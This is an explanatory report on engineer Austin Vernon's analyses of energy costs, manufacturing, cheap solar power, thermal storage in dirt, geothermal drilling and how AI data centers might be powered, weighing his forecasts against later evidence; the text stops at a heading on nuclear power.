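# Austin Vernon on energy, manufacturing and the physical limits of AI growth

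## Who is Austin Vernon, and how does he analyze technology?

Austin Vernon is a chemical engineer who writes a blog about energy, manufacturing and transport. He also runs Standard Thermal, a young company that stores solar energy as heat in piles of dirt. He started the blog in May 2021, and he usually writes about what a physical product costs, why it costs that much, and how far the price could fall. Since 2023 he has taken the same approach to artificial intelligence, asking what it could do for house building, freight and factories, and how to power the computers that run it. His answers bear on a larger dispute about whether very rapid AI progress would speed up the physical economy, or whether the slow work of building power plants, factories and machines would hold it back.

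Austin Vernon briefly described his career to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Austin Vernon* (2022). He has a degree in chemical engineering, worked in a large processing facility where he did a lot of petroleum engineering, and taught himself to write software. In 2022 he was researching CO2 electrolysis, which uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into industrial chemicals, and starting to commercialize it. That year he and Eli Dourado published "Energy Superabundance", a report on what people would do with much cheaper energy.

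By August 2025 Vernon had led Standard Thermal for about two years. Orca Sciences was incubating the company, which had three permanent employees, many contractors and a 100-kilowatt test site in Oklahoma. He also co-authored a journal paper on the same idea with Ken Caldeira and others, *Thermal Energy Storage in Dirt for Repowering Decommissioned Coal Plants* (Wongel, Dowling and colleagues, 2025). His business depends on solar power becoming very cheap, so he brings both first-hand knowledge of the costs and a stake in the answer to his recent posts on solar power.

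Vernon has kept a low profile for a writer with an influential readership. When Patel asked on Twitter for questions to put to him, the co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy proposed "Why so shady?" Vernon replied that fame did not seem necessary, and that he was happy for his ideas to be well known but had less desire to be famous himself. In *FAQ*, Vernon (2021) answers "True" to the complaint that some of his opinions contradict each other, and adds that perfect consistency remains a goal. The newsletters he recommends to subscribers, including Dourado's and Brian Potter's *Construction Physics*, place him among writers who want technology and building to move faster.

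### The 2022 interview

Patel released the conversation in September 2022 on *The Lunar Society*, since renamed the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. It runs two hours and 23 minutes. Patel told listeners that Vernon had "one of the most interesting blogs on the internet". They discussed weapons dropped from orbit, software, car manufacturing, carbon capture, cheap energy, flying cars, nuclear power, solar power and how to beat the stock market. They spent the most time on nuclear power, nearly 25 minutes, followed by software, at 22 minutes.

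Vernon and Patel began with Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX was developing, and Vernon's idea that it could serve as a cheap bomber. Patel liked this sort of speculation because today's weapons seemed to descend directly from those of the Second World War, and this might be a new category. Vernon started with the price. He expected Starship to make launching cargo about 100 times cheaper, and said the effects of so large a change are hard to anticipate. He then turned to the physics, which showed the idea's limits. A tungsten rod as big as a telephone pole, falling from orbit, would strike with the energy of perhaps ten tons of TNT, which is a big bomb but far weaker than a nuclear one.

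Vernon is a generalist, and he was open about the limits of his knowledge. When asked why Russia could not find substitutes for the American chips in its guided weapons, he tried an explanation, then conceded that he might not have a good answer. His estimates are most useful for showing whether something is off by a factor of ten, and less useful for details of a trade he has never worked in.

### Taking a price apart

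*Manufacturing and the US Economy*, a February 2026 post on why American firms struggle to make small batches of custom parts, shows how Vernon usually works. He breaks down the price of a steel part and finds that most of the money goes to what he calls soft costs, which include preparing a quote, programming the machine, spoiling the first piece and writing the invoice. The steel is only a few percent of the price, and the wage of the worker who loads the machine, about $25 an hour, is not the main cost either. The hours of office work add hundreds or thousands of dollars to an order, and a small order has few parts to spread that over.

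He then compares this with what the physical work requires. The cutting and bending may take minutes, but the order takes weeks or months, nearly all of it spent waiting. Machines in such shops may run only 10% to 20% of the time. The office therefore determines both the price and the delay, so it is the part to redesign. SendCutSend has sold custom sheet-metal parts since 2018. A customer uploads a drawing, and software immediately returns a price and a delivery date. The software also programs the machines, schedules the job and prints the shipping label. The parts arrive within days, and annual sales have passed $100 million. Vernon cites no survey of machine shops for his cost split, so SendCutSend's growth is better evidence that the office is the right part to redesign.

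A manager who focused on labor costs in the same shop might have bought a robot arm. Vernon thinks this is often a mistake, because the arm saves cheap hourly work but requires programmers, who are expensive and hard to hire.

Vernon's calculations are sometimes unfavorable to a technology he likes. In a 2022 essay with Stephen Malina, he used a NASA analysis to examine whether a nine-seat electric airliner could match the cost of flying on a Boeing 737, about 14 cents a mile for each passenger. To do so, the small plane would have to fly for less than $1.30 a mile in total. Even with cheaper electricity and batteries, a single pilot and less cautious assumptions about maintenance, it would still cost twice that much. The remaining savings would have to come from a design that is simpler to build and inspect.

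Vernon's method can leave out entire costs, a problem he has run into himself. Writing about his company, Standard Thermal, he says projects usually miss their cost estimates because line items were left out, and much less often because someone misjudged an item that was included. The company built a complete working system early on, partly to find the missing items. This is a good reason to be cautious about any of his figures for things nobody has yet built at scale.

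### Why he prefers factories to big projects

Much of Vernon's optimism rests on the learning curve, in which a product's cost falls by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. If the cost falls 20% per doubling, a $100 product costs $80 after the first doubling, $64 after the second and about $51 after the third. In general, if the cost falls by a fraction *r* per doubling, the cost after *n* doublings is the starting cost times (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Each doubling takes more production than the last, so a product that a factory can make by the million has a great advantage over one that a country builds a few times a decade.

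Factories also retain the knowledge gained in production. In the interview, Vernon cited a study of defects at a car plant by the economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson. As he recounted it, once the plant was up and running, the defect rate stayed the same when workers fell ill or new ones took over. He attributed this to knowledge being built into the production line. Large construction projects have no such line. In the manufacturing post, he writes that they "lack permanent learning curves" and that their costs vary with local wages, suppliers and organization. His example is oil and gas drilling, where costs can differ by two or three times between active regions a few hundred miles apart and be five times as high where nobody drills regularly. Geology must account for part of that gap, so the example supports him only loosely.

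Vernon also favors speed. A mold or die for mass production can take months to make, and the factory may then need to sell hundreds of thousands of parts to break even, which discourages design changes. Laser cutting and 3D printing mostly avoid such tooling, so an engineer can test the next version within days. Waiting also costs money, because a firm pays its engineers whether or not the part has arrived. His model for this is the Toyota Production System, which cuts inventory and waiting and stops the production line to fix faults at their source.

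Vernon prefers making many copies of a thing and changing it often, where physics allows it. But he does not think that small is always cheaper. Steel and other basic materials come from gigantic plants for good reason, and he and Malina note that a container ship's costs improve rapidly with size up to about 5,000 twenty-foot containers, and more slowly after that.

### The units behind his energy estimates

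Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. In *Marginal Supply Sets Wholesale Electricity Cost*, Vernon compares power to speed and energy to distance. A heater with a power of 2 kilowatts (kW) that runs for three hours uses 6 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy, and a thousand kilowatt-hours make a megawatt-hour (MWh). The difference matters commercially because solar, wind, nuclear and geothermal plants can produce a lot of energy cheaply, but not always when customers want it. A gas plant can more economically adjust its output to meet demand.

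Engineers quote the cost of building a power plant in dollars per kilowatt of maximum output, and the cost of its electricity in dollars per megawatt-hour. Whether $1,000 per kilowatt is a good price depends on the plant's capacity factor, which is its actual yearly output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. One kilowatt of capacity yields 8.76 MWh in a year at full power, 2.19 MWh at a capacity factor of 25%, and 7.88 MWh at 90%. A plant running at 90% therefore spreads the same building cost over 3.6 times as much electricity as one running at 25%.

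The levelized cost brings all this into a single number. It is the average price per unit of energy that pays back a plant's building, financing and running costs over its life. In simplified form:

levelized cost = (building cost per kW × yearly repayment rate) ÷ (8.76 × capacity factor) + running cost per MWh

In his post on Standard Thermal, Vernon uses the best US case for solar power from the 2025 edition of Lazard's annual cost report. Construction at $1,150 per kilowatt adds $34 to each megawatt-hour and operation adds $4, for a total of $38. Assuming a capacity factor of 30%, each kilowatt yields about 2.6 MWh a year, so the $34 per MWh adds up to roughly $89 a year, a little under 8% of the construction cost. Almost the whole price of solar power goes toward repaying the cost of construction, so that price depends heavily on construction costs and interest rates.

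A battery price of "$100 per kilowatt-hour" can mislead because it is a one-time price for the capacity to store a kilowatt-hour, which the owner can use thousands of times. Vernon and Malina estimate that on a cargo ship, with 180 charges a year and 5% interest, every $100 per kilowatt-hour of battery price adds about $35 to the cost of each megawatt-hour the battery delivers.

### What he has written about AI

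Vernon's archive holds 75 entries from May 2021 to July 2026. The earliest include tutorials on cryptography, and energy soon takes over. The pace dropped from 16 posts in 2023 to five in 2024, when, by his own account, he was spending his evenings studying for Standard Thermal. Eleven posts deal with war and weapons, from Russia's shortage of guided bombs to drones and the US Navy's shipbuilding. Six have AI or automation as their main subject, and Vernon sums up each of them in a line or so:

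| Date | Subject | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | AI tutors | AI could transform schools, but it is unclear how many people want that |
| April 2023 | House-building robots | Humanoid robots could build an ordinary house in a day |
| April 2024 | Off-grid data centers, with their own power and no connection to the public network | Solar panels and batteries can be an attractive supply if the design suits them |
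| October 2024 | Driverless transport | Human driving makes transport ten times as expensive |
| December 2024 | AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in companies | Agents need a different environment from human workers to make use of their speed |
| July 2025 | Automated logistics | It will heavily affect a third of GDP |

Vernon's February 2026 manufacturing post includes a short passage on AI as an "accelerant". He argues that cheaper programming lets small teams start the kind of digitized factory that used to need much more capital.

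None of the 75 entries is about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Nor is any about explosive growth, meaning economic growth many times faster than today's, often put at 30% a year or more. The end of *Rapid Construction Techniques*, Vernon's post on house building, comes closest to discussing explosive growth. He doubts that AI programs without bodies would raise productivity quickly, since a limited share of jobs can be done entirely from a computer. Robots could do the physical jobs, and he estimates that the United States would need about 11 million new robots a year for its labor force to grow at double-digit rates. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, though 10% annual growth in the labor force is still well short of 30% growth in the economy.

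Vernon writes briefly about the dangers of technology and is mostly hopeful. In their essay, he and Malina grant that people could use drones for attacks and that biological manufacturing is "famously dual use", but they predict that the benefits will outweigh the harm, especially with thoughtful precautions. In his manufacturing post, he lists AI among the critical industries where he fears that regulators will block new technology. He has published no forecast of how fast AI could make the whole economy grow. He has published estimates for solar panels, trucks, robots and machine shops, but a forecast based on them would require some conclusions that he has not drawn himself.

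## How cheap could energy become, and what would that change?

Vernon's largest claim about the physical economy is that energy could become cheap enough for people to use several times as much of it, which would make them far better off. In *Energy Superabundance*, Vernon and Dourado define a society with superabundant energy as one that uses 40 kilowatts per person around the clock. The figure covers all uses, including factories and freight, and counts primary energy, meaning the energy in coal, oil or gas before an engine or power plant converts it. In 2019 the world averaged 2.4 kilowatts per person, the United States 9.2 and Iceland 20.5. Their threshold is about twice Iceland's level, though they admit that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

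An American would have to use more than four times as much energy as today to reach it, and the average person worldwide about 17 times as much. When Vernon spoke to Patel in 2022, he talked more modestly of doubling energy use in rich countries and multiplying it by about ten in Africa.

Energy would have to become very cheap before people used that much. Vernon and Dourado estimate how cheap from the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much more people buy when a price falls. They use a long-run figure of −0.572 from a survey of earlier studies, so a 1% price cut raises energy use by a little under 0.6%. At that elasticity, energy use would double only after the price fell by 70%. By the same formula, Americans would reach 40 kilowatts after a fall of about 92%. Rising incomes would increase demand too, so the necessary cut could be smaller.

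### What people might do with it

The extra energy could go into faster long-distance travel. A Boeing 747 flying from Los Angeles to Sydney burns fuel containing about 2,000 megawatt-hours. SpaceX has proposed carrying passengers on its Starship rocket, which could make such a trip in about an hour. The methane in a fully fueled Starship contains over 16,000 megawatt-hours, and making it from electricity would take more, so Vernon and Dourado put the total at about 40,000. The electricity for one flight would cost $1.6 million at $40 per megawatt-hour and $400,000 at $10. Vernon and Dourado suggest that by 2050 long-distance travel may use as much energy as humanity now uses for everything. Rockets would first have to become far safer, and cheap energy does little to help with that.

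Cheaper energy would save little on desalination. Turning seawater into 1,000 gallons of fresh water takes about 10 kilowatt-hours, which costs 50 cents at $50 per megawatt-hour, so even free electricity would save only that much. Cheap energy matters more for condensing water from the air, which takes 70 times as much energy. The electricity for 1,000 gallons costs $35 at $50 per megawatt-hour and $3.50 at $5. Vernon and Dourado expect machines that condense water from the air to find a niche market in dry places that now receive water by truck.

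Indoor farming would need even cheaper power. Vernon and Dourado cite an estimate that growing a kilogram of wheat indoors takes almost 400 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Even at $5 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost $2, several times what the wheat sells for. If better plants and lamps reduced the requirement to 30 kilowatt-hours, the electricity would cost 15 cents, but growing all the world's wheat and rice indoors would still take twice today's global electricity production. They think indoor crops will probably remain more expensive than field crops for decades.

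Vernon and Dourado expect no dramatic fall in steel prices even with very cheap energy, because coal accounts for only about a sixth of the cost of steel. Vernon said that chips would probably remain the limit on computing for a while.

Their oddest prediction is a "carbon shortage". If electricity regularly cost less than $20 per megawatt-hour, chemical plants could make ethylene, a raw material for plastics, from air and water at a competitive price. Each ton of polyethylene made this way would store more than three tons of carbon dioxide. At three billion tons of plastic a year, the industry would remove all of humanity's past emissions from the air in about 150 years, provided that all the plastic went to landfill and other emissions fell to zero. Governments might then have to tax carbon removal. Vernon told Patel that the chance of this happening eventually was "extremely high", but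 that it would be hard to reach by 2100 without a lot of growth. Vernon had a stake in the idea through his work on CO2 electrolysis.

### What learning curves can do for solar power

Most of these uses depend on electricity at $20 per megawatt-hour or less, and Vernon expects solar power to reach that price first. His July 2021 post *Solar PV's Path to Dominance* starts from the learning curve for solar panels, which get roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling. Five doublings would reduce the price to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its starting level.

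But panels made up only about a third of the cost of a large solar farm. Five doublings would reduce the cost of the farm by 22% if nothing else changed, and even free panels would reduce it by only about a third. Vernon expects the rest of the savings to come from more powerful panels, because a farm would need fewer of them, and so fewer racks and less wiring, land and labor.

Solar farms also have to sell power outside the middle of the day, because the price drops when many of them produce at once. Owners can install more panels than the farm's inverter can handle. The inverter converts the panels' direct current into the alternating current the grid uses. A farm with 125 megawatts of panels and a 100-megawatt inverter wastes some power at noon but delivers its full 100 megawatts for more hours. A battery can store the surplus for sale after sunset. As panels and batteries get cheaper,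 owners can afford more of both and compete with other power plants for more of the day.

Vernon tested this with hourly prices from PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. He considered it perhaps the least favorable grid for solar, since its region has weaker sunlight and cheap gas from Pennsylvania. He concluded that solar and batteries could dominate there if installed solar panels became 50% cheaper and batteries 70% cheaper. The model is rough because it uses average prices and holds them constant, although he acknowledges that more solar power would lower them. Averages also don't show long cloudy spells in winter, and he wanted to keep existing gas plants for those.

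Vernon's price forecasts have done well so far, though the one for solar panels was too cautious. In 2021 he thought batteries were about five doublings away from $80 per kilowatt-hour and might get there before 2030. In 2022 he and Dourado wrote that they would not be surprised if solar panels reached $200 per kilowatt by 2030. By August 2025, Vernon put panels at $80 per kilowatt on the world market and installed batteries at less than $100 per kilowatt-hour in much of the world.

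The United States had gained much less. American buyers still paid $200 to $250 per kilowatt for panels, and Vernon blamed tariffs, permitting and the electrical code for keeping battery installations expensive. The PJM forecast depends on those American prices. Factories have cut equipment costs about as fast as he hoped, but high trade barriers and slow permits can still keep power expensive.

### Why solar power might replace oil

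In a companion post that month, Vernon argued that humanity usually relies on one marginal energy source, the one that meets additional demand. That source determines how much work people can do and where. Grain was once that source because it fed workers and draft animals. Coal followed, and oil took over after the Second World War because it was easy to ship and could run anything from a car to a power station. Demand for the marginal source tends to grow until supplies are tight. Since 1973 oil has been more expensive and its price less stable, so industry has turned to coal and gas for much of its heat, electricity and chemicals.

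Solar panels have some of oil's advantages. Over 30 years, one panel produces as much electricity as ten tons of coal, which weighs about 300 times as much as the panel, so even a country with terrible roads can import energy as panels. Panels can charge a drill or supply an aluminum smelter. Sunlight is also spread far more evenly than oil, and even Scotland gets half as much as sunnier places.

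Vernon thinks solar power can replace oil only if it bypasses the electric grid. A grid connection adds several hundred dollars per kilowatt to the cost of a power plant and can delay it by years. Customers also pay more than twice the wholesale price of electricity, largely because of the cost of wires, so even free power from a distant solar farm would leave them with a substantial bill. Heavy industry cannot afford these costs, so Vernon wants panels to supply a factory, a truck depot or a heat store directly.

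Vernon's most optimistic estimate for a simple off-grid solar array is $100 per kilowatt, with electricity at about $5 per megawatt-hour if the owner pays 8% interest. Repaying $100 at that rate over 30 years costs about $8.90 a year, which works out to $5 per megawatt-hour at a capacity factor of 20%, when a kilowatt of panels yields 1.75 megawatt-hours a year. In a cloudier place with a capacity factor of 12%, the same power would cost about $8.45. Running costs would add perhaps $2 per megawatt-hour. To reach $100 per kilowatt, the array would have to become much cheaper, since panels alone cost $80 per kilowatt on the world market and his company's target for everything else is $100 to $150.

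Cheap panels would also need machines that can use their power, just as oil had little value beyond lamps before engines and refineries. The technologies Vernon lists include electric vehicles, large batteries, cheap equipment for making hydrogen, and heat storage. He notes that people can take decades, or even centuries, to learn to use a new energy source well.

Superabundance within a decade would need many more solar panel factories as well as lower prices. Raising every American's energy use from 9.2 to 40 kilowatts would require roughly 20 terawatts of panels, assuming that one unit of electricity does the work of two and a half units of fuel and that panels average 20% of their rated output. Vernon says the world's factories can make nearly one terawatt of panels a year, so making that many would take all of them about 20 years.

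### Storing summer heat for winter

Vernon has changed his emphasis on storage. In 2022 he told Patel that he did not see it as a limit, because many energy-hungry processes, such as making chemicals or rocket fuel, could run whenever power was available. But he had pointed out in a 2021 post that equipment for making hydrogen is expensive, and that running it for only a quarter of the day quadruples the equipment cost per unit of output. By 2025 he was running Standard Thermal, which aims to provide steady energy throughout the year.

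Standard Thermal's design uses electricity from nearby solar panels to heat a large mound of dirt to 600°C or more. Pipes then carry the heat to a factory, a town's heating system or the steam turbines of a former coal plant. Dirt conducts heat poorly, so a mound tens of meters across can take years to cool. Vernon calculates that a ton of dirt stores 80 kilowatt-hours when its temperature rises by 400°C. Piling it up costs about $1 a ton, or just over one cent per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity. Heaters and pipes cost more, and he aims to keep the total below 10 cents per kilowatt-hour of capacity, about a thousandth of the price of a battery.

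According to models he cites, each megawatt of steady supply in a typical US location would need 1,500 megawatt-hours of storage, enough for about two months. That storage would cost $150,000 at his target price, compared with $150 million for batteries at $100 per kilowatt-hour.

The energy itself also has to be cheap. Vernon expects to build solar arrays in the United States for $300 to $350 per kilowatt by laying the panels nearly flat on simple racks and leaving out the grid connection. He expects them to produce power for as little as $16 per megawatt-hour, equivalent to natural gas at $4.70 per thousand cubic feet. Gas at the main US trading hub cost $3 to $4 in 2025, though most customers pay 1.5 to 3 times the hub price for delivered gas. Heat from dirt might therefore compete with gas in parts of the United States, and more easily where fuel is expensive. It is harder to make competitive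 electricity, because turning the heat back into power recovers only 40% to 45% of the original energy. This raises the energy cost from $16 to between $36 and $40 per megawatt-hour of electricity, before the cost of the storage and the turbine.

By August 2025 the company had built its test array in Oklahoma, which took six months including permits, and had spent ten months testing heaters until they failed. Vernon wanted his heating system to cost $10 per kilowatt, while ready-made ones can cost hundreds of dollars. He planned to build the first systems for customers in 2026. According to Innolope's *Standard Thermal Corp*, a summary of a securities filing, the company reported in April 2026 that it had raised $10.8 million. The filing lists Vernon as an executive and director and Dourado as a director. Both men have a role in a business that would benefit if investors and officials accepted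 the argument of their 2022 paper.

A competitor, Antora Energy, has already built heat storage on an industrial scale. Pattanaik (2026) reported in May that its 5-gigawatt-hour system at a South Dakota biofuels plant was delivering energy less than a year after construction began. The system heats carbon blocks to as much as 2,400°C and can supply a factory for several days, according to Energy-Storage.news' *US startup Antora deploys 5GWh thermal energy storage system at biofuels facility*. Vernon thinks such highly engineered systems will lose to batteries, which are also good at storing energy for a day or so. Antora's success shows that factories will buy stored heat, but Vernon's cost estimate for storing it for months still needs a full-size test.

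### Would cheap energy make the economy grow faster?

Vernon and Dourado expect cheap energy to lower the cost of existing goods and, more importantly, to make new goods and services worth producing. They claim that "higher energy consumption directly increases economic growth", citing a 2011 study by the economists Ansgar Belke, Frauke Dobnik and Christian Dreger, but they do not say by how much. Studies of this kind usually test whether changes in energy use help predict later growth. A positive result is some evidence for the claim, but it does not show how much richer a country would become by using four times as much energy.

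The main objection is that energy accounts for only a small share of the economy. If energy spending is 6% of gross domestic product (GDP) and the price of energy halves, the same output costs about 3% less to produce. That gives the economy a one-time gain of roughly 3%. Economists call the general rule Hulten's theorem.

This first estimate leaves out the extra energy that people would use at the lower price. A rough correction, using the elasticity that Vernon and Dourado cite, raises the gain from halving the price to 3.6% of GDP. A 90% price cut would bring about 9%, and free energy about 14%. Spread over 20 years, even the gain from free energy would add less than 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

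The correction could still be too small, because it assumes that people would respond to very cheap energy much as they have responded to ordinary price changes. Vernon argues that new uses follow a cheap energy source, as cars and airliners followed oil. A study he and Dourado cite offers some support. It covers lighting, heating and passenger transport in Britain over 210 years, and found that demand responded much more strongly to price in the 1800s than it does now. With an elasticity of −1.5, a 90% price cut would be worth about 26% of GDP. Spread over 20 years, that would add a little more than one percentage point a year to growth, far short of explosive growth at 30% or more.

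Another difficulty, which Patel raised in the interview, is that energy use per person in the United States has not risen since the 1970s, even though GDP per person has. Vernon replied that saving energy gets harder as machines approach their physical limits. He also said that the ultimate limit on the economy is human capital (people's skills and knowledge), and that when energy is scarce, people waste it on finding ways to use less energy.

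In 2025 Vernon went further, writing that the world had "arguably been energy-constrained for fifty years". His evidence is mostly that growth slowed around the time oil became expensive, and that regions with large coal reserves have done best since. But other things changed in the 1970s too, and when oil prices fell sharply in 1986 and stayed fairly low through the 1990s, rich countries did not return to the growth rates of the 1950s and 1960s. Iceland also fits poorly with the strongest version of his claim. Its people use more than twice as much energy per person as Americans, partly because cheap hydropower attracts aluminum smelters, but they are not twice as rich.

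Vernon's argument is more convincing for poor countries, where many people cannot get reliable energy at any reasonable price. In Helmand, a dry province of Afghanistan, farmers installed solar-powered pumps, and the irrigation raised yields across the province. The pumps needed no grid or batteries, because farmers could water their fields while the sun shone.

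## What could power AI data centers, and how fast could it be built?

Data center operators want their AI chips running day and night. Each modern graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI work, needs about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, according to E Source's *Why are batteries becoming essential for AI data center load management?* A site with a gigawatt of power, which is a million kilowatts, can therefore run 600,000 to 700,000 GPUs. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) estimated that the United States would need 100 gigawatts of new power by 2030.

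Shortages and local opposition slow construction. The grid often has no spare transmission capacity, and new gas power plants can be delayed when turbines are hard to get, as North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* warned. Chips and memory are scarce too. According to the law firm Troutman's *Off-Grid Data Centers* (2026), local opposition has delayed $64 billion of US projects.

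Some developers have responded by building their own power plants on site. Michael Thomas, founder of the research firm Cleanview, counted about 2 gigawatts of this capacity in operation and thought it could reach 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

### Vernon's case for going off-grid

Vernon thought it "obvious" that many data centers would arrange their own power, as he wrote in an email that the economics blog *Marginal Revolution* published in March 2024 (Vernon 2024, *Austin Vernon on utilities (from my email)*). He said independent companies already knew how to build and finance power plants, and batteries had made it easier to assemble a reliable system. He admired Texas, where peak demand had risen from 69 gigawatts in 2018 to 85 in 2023 and the lightly regulated market was adding solar farms and batteries quickly.

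A month later, in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, Vernon argued for running data centers on solar panels and batteries. In 2025 he extended the off-grid argument to heavy industry.

Land for solar panels would be harder to find than the panels themselves. The panels for a one-gigawatt data center would cover roughly 20,000 acres, or about 30 square miles. At a capacity factor of 20%, 100 gigawatts of steady power would take at least 500 gigawatts of panels, about half of what the world's factories can make in a year.

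### What an idle hour costs

Computers cost far more than the electricity they use, so it can be worth spending heavily to keep them running. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes two campuses that OpenAI is renting from Oracle, one in Texas and one in New Mexico, both with their own power. Together they have 2.7 gigawatts of computers, and the contracts are worth over $150 billion. If the contracts run for five years, the rent is about $11 billion a year per gigawatt, or $1,270 for each megawatt-hour the computers use.

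S&P Global (2026) estimated that in Texas, electricity from a new, efficient gas plant would cost $61 per megawatt-hour, while electricity from a new plant with solar panels and batteries would cost $130. Vernon estimated in 2022 that a gas turbine plant cost around $700 per kilowatt to build. With a 30-year loan at 8% interest, the annual payments would be about 9% of the amount borrowed.

| For one gigawatt of computers over a year | Cost |
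|---|---|
| Renting the computers | $11.1 billion |
| Electricity from solar and batteries | $1.14 billion |
| Electricity from gas | $0.53 billion |
| Leaving the computers idle 1% of the time | $0.11 billion |
| Owning a gas plant as a backup | $0.06 billion |

Solar power would cost this owner an extra $600 million a year, a little over 5% of the rent. If solar panels allowed the site to open a year sooner, that year's profit might cover several years of the extra cost. A backup gas plant would pay for itself if it prevented about 49 idle hours a year. Turbines have become scarce since 2022, but even at three times the price, the plant would need to prevent only about 150 idle hours a year, or six days.

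Backup is attractive because getting the last few percent of reliability from solar and wind is expensive. Without batteries, raising a data center's renewable supply from 95% to 99.9% of its needs can take five times as many panels and wind turbines as reaching 95%. Batteries help overnight but do little during a dull winter month. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* proposes storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns, and estimates that this would save a one-gigawatt site $1.1 billion a year compared with batteries alone. That saving is nearly as large as the entire solar power bill S&P Global estimates, so the two estimates must assume very different sites or levels of reliability.

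### How off-grid solar has performed

Kyle Baranko and colleagues popularized the off-grid idea in December 2024, eight months after Vernon's post. They modeled sites that combined solar panels and batteries with backup gas generators. According to figures in North American Clean Energy, a system that got 90% of its energy from the sun would cost $23 more per megawatt-hour than gas. S&P Global estimated a gap of $69 for solar and batteries. The studies used different assumptions, but together they suggest that getting the last tenth of the energy from solar and batteries accounts for much of the extra cost, and that keeping some gas generators is cheaper.

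The best operating evidence for solar and batteries comes from Crusoe, which builds AI data centers. Its solar and battery site was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*, and Crusoe is expanding it from four computing modules to 24. The site was unavailable for about 41 hours, which would be 70 over a full year. With that much downtime, a backup gas plant would pay for itself at Vernon's old turbine price but not at three times that price. However, the data doesn't cover a full year, and the site is tiny compared with OpenAI's. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, sees solar and batteries as a good fit for small data centers that will work alongside gigawatt-scale ones.

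FFD Power is installing solar panels and batteries for a cryptocurrency company's off-grid data center in southern Nevada, according to pv magazine's *Off-grid and on-site* (2026). Cryptocurrency miners are a natural first market for off-grid solar because they can usually tolerate interruptions better than a company serving AI to customers.

### Why the largest sites chose gas

Vernon was right that data centers would build their own power supplies, but the largest ones mostly run on gas. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI's Texas campus will use over 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Their total capacity is more than 2.1 gigawatts, for 1.4 gigawatts of computers. Some of the surplus runs the cooling, and the rest lets engines stop for repairs. A single large gas plant would be a poor substitute because it would be out of service too often. According to S&P Global, a typical plant is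 down for 788 hours a year, with breakdowns taking 2% of the time and planned maintenance another 7%.

Anthropic and Meta have each ordered 300 to 500 megawatts of even smaller, half-megawatt engines. These orders fit Vernon's preference for factory mass production, even though the engines burn gas.

Vernon never expected gas to disappear soon. In February 2022 he published the post "Natural Gas is a Fuel of the Future", and Isegoria's *Natural gas is a fuel of the future* (2022) quotes his explanation of why gas plants are cheap. A gas turbine burns compressed gas and air, and the exhaust spins a generator. Coal, nuclear and geothermal plants need a boiler, a bulky steam turbine, a condenser to turn the steam back into water, and equipment to purify and pump that water.

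Gas engines still need to be paired with batteries. When a large data center switches its GPUs between tasks, its demand can jump by tens of megawatts within milliseconds, and an off-grid site has no wider network to absorb the change. In July 2026, Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) reported that local backlash and worries about reliability were also complicating plans for large off-grid sites.

### Geothermal power and the limits of drilling

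Geothermal plants can run day and night without fuel, and rock is hot everywhere at sufficient depth. Vernon has drilled wells for a living and has followed the industry closely since 2022. In July 2022, he stressed that rock conducts heat slowly, so after water circulating in a well cools the nearby rock, the rock takes a long time to warm up again. He calculated that even a sealed well 20 kilometers deep would collect only enough heat for 2 to 3 megawatts of electricity. The well would cost $20 to $30 per megawatt-hour, not including the turbine.

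Geothermal companies therefore try to bring the water into contact with more rock. Fervo fractures the rock between two horizontal wells and pumps water from one to the other, a method called enhanced geothermal. Eavor drills many long holes that form a closed loop, like a radiator. This avoids fracturing and loses almost no water, but it takes far more drilling.

In *Evaluating Geothermal Learning Curves*, Vernon (2023) argued that drilling could improve almost as fast as solar panels. Drillers see at once whether a new bit works, and manufacturers can make bits in batches as small as 50. The few available studies suggested that drilling speeds up by 5% to 15% with each doubling of experience, and he thought the hours spent cutting rock might improve by up to 20%. Eavor's first commercial project, in Germany, required drilling nearly 1.2 million feet. Vernon estimated that the project alone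 might cut the cost per foot by 60%, and that such a system might deliver heat for $20 per megawatt-hour, half the price of European gas.

Vernon was too hopeful about Eavor, a geothermal company that struggled with drilling. *Updating on Geothermal's 2025 Progress (in 2026)* (Vernon, 2026) puts the cost of its heat at $25 to $40 per megawatt-hour, about the same as gas. The heat could still suit a town's heating system, but it is no use to a data center because the plant turns only about 12% of it into electricity.

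Vernon noted in *Another Year of Progress* that the geothermal company Fervo had cut its drilling time from over 70 days to under 20 by September 2024. Further gains will be smaller, because crews now spend most of their time on jobs other than cutting rock, such as lining the hole with steel pipe and cementing it. If cutting rock takes half the time, doubling the cutting speed shortens the whole job by only a quarter. Fervo's pilot also lost 10% to 20% of its water underground. Most good sites are in the mountainous western United States.

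Investors are more excited about geothermal power than Vernon is. Fervo, a geothermal company, was worth over $10 billion after its first day of trading in May 2026 (Blum, 2026, *The earth beneath your feet just minted a $10 billion company*). Its first large plant, Cape Station in Utah, costs $7,000 per kilowatt, and the company told S&P Global that the next 400 megawatts would cost $5,500 per kilowatt. Fervo planned to start generating in the last quarter of 2026. The Energy Transitions Commission projects that geothermal costs at good US sites could fall to $3,000 per kilowatt by 2050, which would bring the cost of electricity to about $50 per megawatt-hour.

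Florian Mueller, Bjarne Steffen and Tobias Schmidt examined cost data for 206 geothermal plants and found that building costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity, as ThinkGeoEnergy reported. They concluded that much of what developers learn applies only locally. CleanTechnica (2025) argues that even a 40% improvement would leave enhanced geothermal far more expensive than its main rivals. Most of the plants in Mueller's data used natural pockets of hot water, so they are an imperfect guide to Fervo's factory-like drilling in one place, but the findings still support Vernon's caution. He thinks geothermal might well supply more than 1% of electricity, but he has only slightly raised his odds of it exceeding 10%, and he expects the second or tenth plant to be a harder test than the first.

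### Nuclear power

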